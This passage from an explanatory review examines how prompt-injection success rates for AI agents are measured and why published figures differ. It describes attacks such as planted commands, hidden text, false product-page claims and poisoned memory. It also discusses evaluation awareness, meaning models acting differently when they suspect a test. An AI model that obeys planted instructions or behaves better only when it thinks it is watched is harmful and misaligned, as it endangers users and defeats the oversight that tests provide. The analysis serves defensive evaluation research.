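The paper attributes the gap between the earlier rates and its own rate of zero mainly to wording. Some of the earlier studies used programs that refined the attack text by trial and error, often producing odd phrasing that safety training doesn't cover. Hand-written attacks look more like the ones models have learned to reject.

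This can't explain the whole gap, because people wrote WASP's injections too. The audit's 58% for WASP is a partial score that counts agents that began an attack, while the June benchmark counted only completed goals on longer tasks. The models are also newer, which could account for much of the improvement. Saban tried a simple automated attacker, with up to five attempts per attack, and it failed in all 100 runs. A stronger one might have succeeded, but the paper doesn't test that.

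### Why the rates differ

| Test | What the rate counts | Attack text | Tries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 competition | Attempts that cause the harmful act and usually conceal it | People revise it | Many, and each one counts | 0.5–8.5%, by model |
| INFUSE | Runs in which the injection influences the agent's actions | Fixed | One | 3.2–41.9%, by model |
| June 2026 benchmark, longer browser tasks | Runs in which the agent carries out the planted goal | Fixed | One | 0% |
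| Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5 | Attacks that succeed, out of those the model meets | A program revises it | 100 per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards |

The choice of denominator can change a success rate many times over, so a company could quote whichever accurate figure suited it. Participants in the March competition succeeded in 3.2% of all their attempts. They asked for a formal judgement on only about a quarter of those attempts, and 12.8% of that quarter succeeded. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5, but they beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the final results.

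Two published success rates for browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ widely. In a test reported by Anthropic, 13.8% of attacks succeeded when the model had no extra safeguards. The June paper cites another Anthropic figure, that attackers who could keep trying succeeded in 49.4% of scenarios. The second rate counts a scenario as a failure if even one attack works, so it can be high even when the model resists most attacks. The tests may also have differed in other ways.

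Retries also help an attacker, as in the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat described. Revising the text between tries, as BrowseSafe++ allowed, can help further.

The definition of success can matter even more, as the gap between WASP's partial and full scores showed. Scores also depend on which tasks researchers include. To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues picked tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without any defence, attacks on these tasks succeeded 58.2% of the time, about three times INFUSE's overall average.

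A fair comparison between two models needs the same attacks, number of tries, surrounding software and judge, because differences in attack success rates between papers mostly reflect differences in their tests.

### Results from developers and governments

The newest figures come from the models' developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document. Opus 5 had already stopped every attack in Anthropic's browser test. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

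These statements compare a model with its predecessor from the same company, so they don't show which company's models are safer. The tests also change. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark.

Better resistance to injections doesn't make a model safer in every respect. In Anthropic's comparison of coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model. The comparison left out the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

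The developers' injection tests cover coding, computer use and browsing. They mainly measure behavioural control and, where the planted text is hidden, content injection. An agent could pass all of them and still believe a false laboratory result on a lamp's product page, or save a stranger's preference as its user's own.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reviews the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 section by section. Prompt injection comes under agentic safety, while the UK AI Security Institute's testing comes under alignment, which concerns the model's own conduct more than attacks by outsiders. A government test of a model therefore doesn't necessarily measure its resistance to traps. None of the three public tests described above includes Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

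Staff from the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped with the March competition and co-wrote the paper on it. Both bodies received the full set of attacks, while each participating company received only those on its own models and on open models. The two bodies could therefore test a new Claude model with attacks that worked on GPT-5 and that Anthropic may never have seen.

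### What a low rate shows

If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.025^(1/n),

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For the 140 failed browser attacks in the June benchmark, this comes to 2.6%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the runs reused the same few websites and types of attack and so weren't independent.

The formula also covers only attacks like those in the test, so it gives no limit for an attacker who writes persuasive falsehoods instead of the commands the test used. A zero is still useful because it shows that simple, well-known attacks no longer work in that setting, which makes attacks harder for someone with little skill.

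A low attack success rate can also reflect the agent's incompetence, as it did in WASP. In the June benchmark, GPT-5.4 could complete the unattacked version of the task in only 10 of the 20 runs that copied techniques from earlier papers, so Saban reported the results for those ten runs separately. Other researchers could do the same, because a failed attack isn't evidence of resistance if the agent can't complete the task even without the attack.

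### How quickly a fixed test ages

In the Anthropic browser test that the June paper cites, attackers succeeded in 49.4% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 but only 1.3% against Sonnet 4.6. A fixed set of attacks that challenged the older model might reveal almost no weaknesses in the newer one. A low score on old attacks doesn't show whether developers fixed the underlying weakness or the model learned to recognise familiar kinds of attack.

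Publishing attacks speeds up this ageing and also helps criminals. Dziemian and colleagues released their test software but only 95 of the attacks, chosen because they had succeeded against Qwen and failed on every closed model. A developer who ran this public set on the closed models from the competition would therefore expect almost none of the attacks to succeed. Developers can test against the harder attacks only by requesting an evaluation.

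Saban argues the opposite, that researchers should release either the exact attack text or the program that generated it, because otherwise nobody can check a published rate. Both concerns are reasonable. An independent body could hold the attacks and run them on request, which would protect the text and still let others check the result, but outsiders would have to trust that body.

Repeating the test with new attacks partly avoids the problem. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold a competition every quarter, with new scenarios and current models. But results from different rounds won't be directly comparable unless some older models are tested again.

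### When the model suspects a test

A test predicts how an agent will behave in use only if the agent behaves the same way when it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines what Anthropic reports about this for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator examined the model's internal activations for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, the investigator found signs strong enough to connect that belief to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

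As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour gets better or worse. The audits also weren't injection tests, so the 43% can't be used to correct an attack success rate.

A model that suspects it is in an injection test may not respond as it would in real use. It might take extra care with a planted instruction because it expects someone to grade its response, which would make the measured rate of following such instructions too low. It might also follow the instruction because it thinks the money and files aren't real, which would make the rate too high.

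Whether a model's caution in a test would also protect a real user depends mostly on what made it suspicious. If the planted instruction itself looks like a test, a real attack would probably look like one too, and the model would be just as cautious. But a model that reacts to an artificial website may not be cautious on a real one. Saban's attacks, for example, could include web addresses ending in ".test", which real sites don't use because it is reserved for testing.

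Researchers could check for this by running the same attack in settings that differ only in how realistic they look. If the attack succeeds more often in the more realistic settings, the success rate from the artificial version understates the danger.
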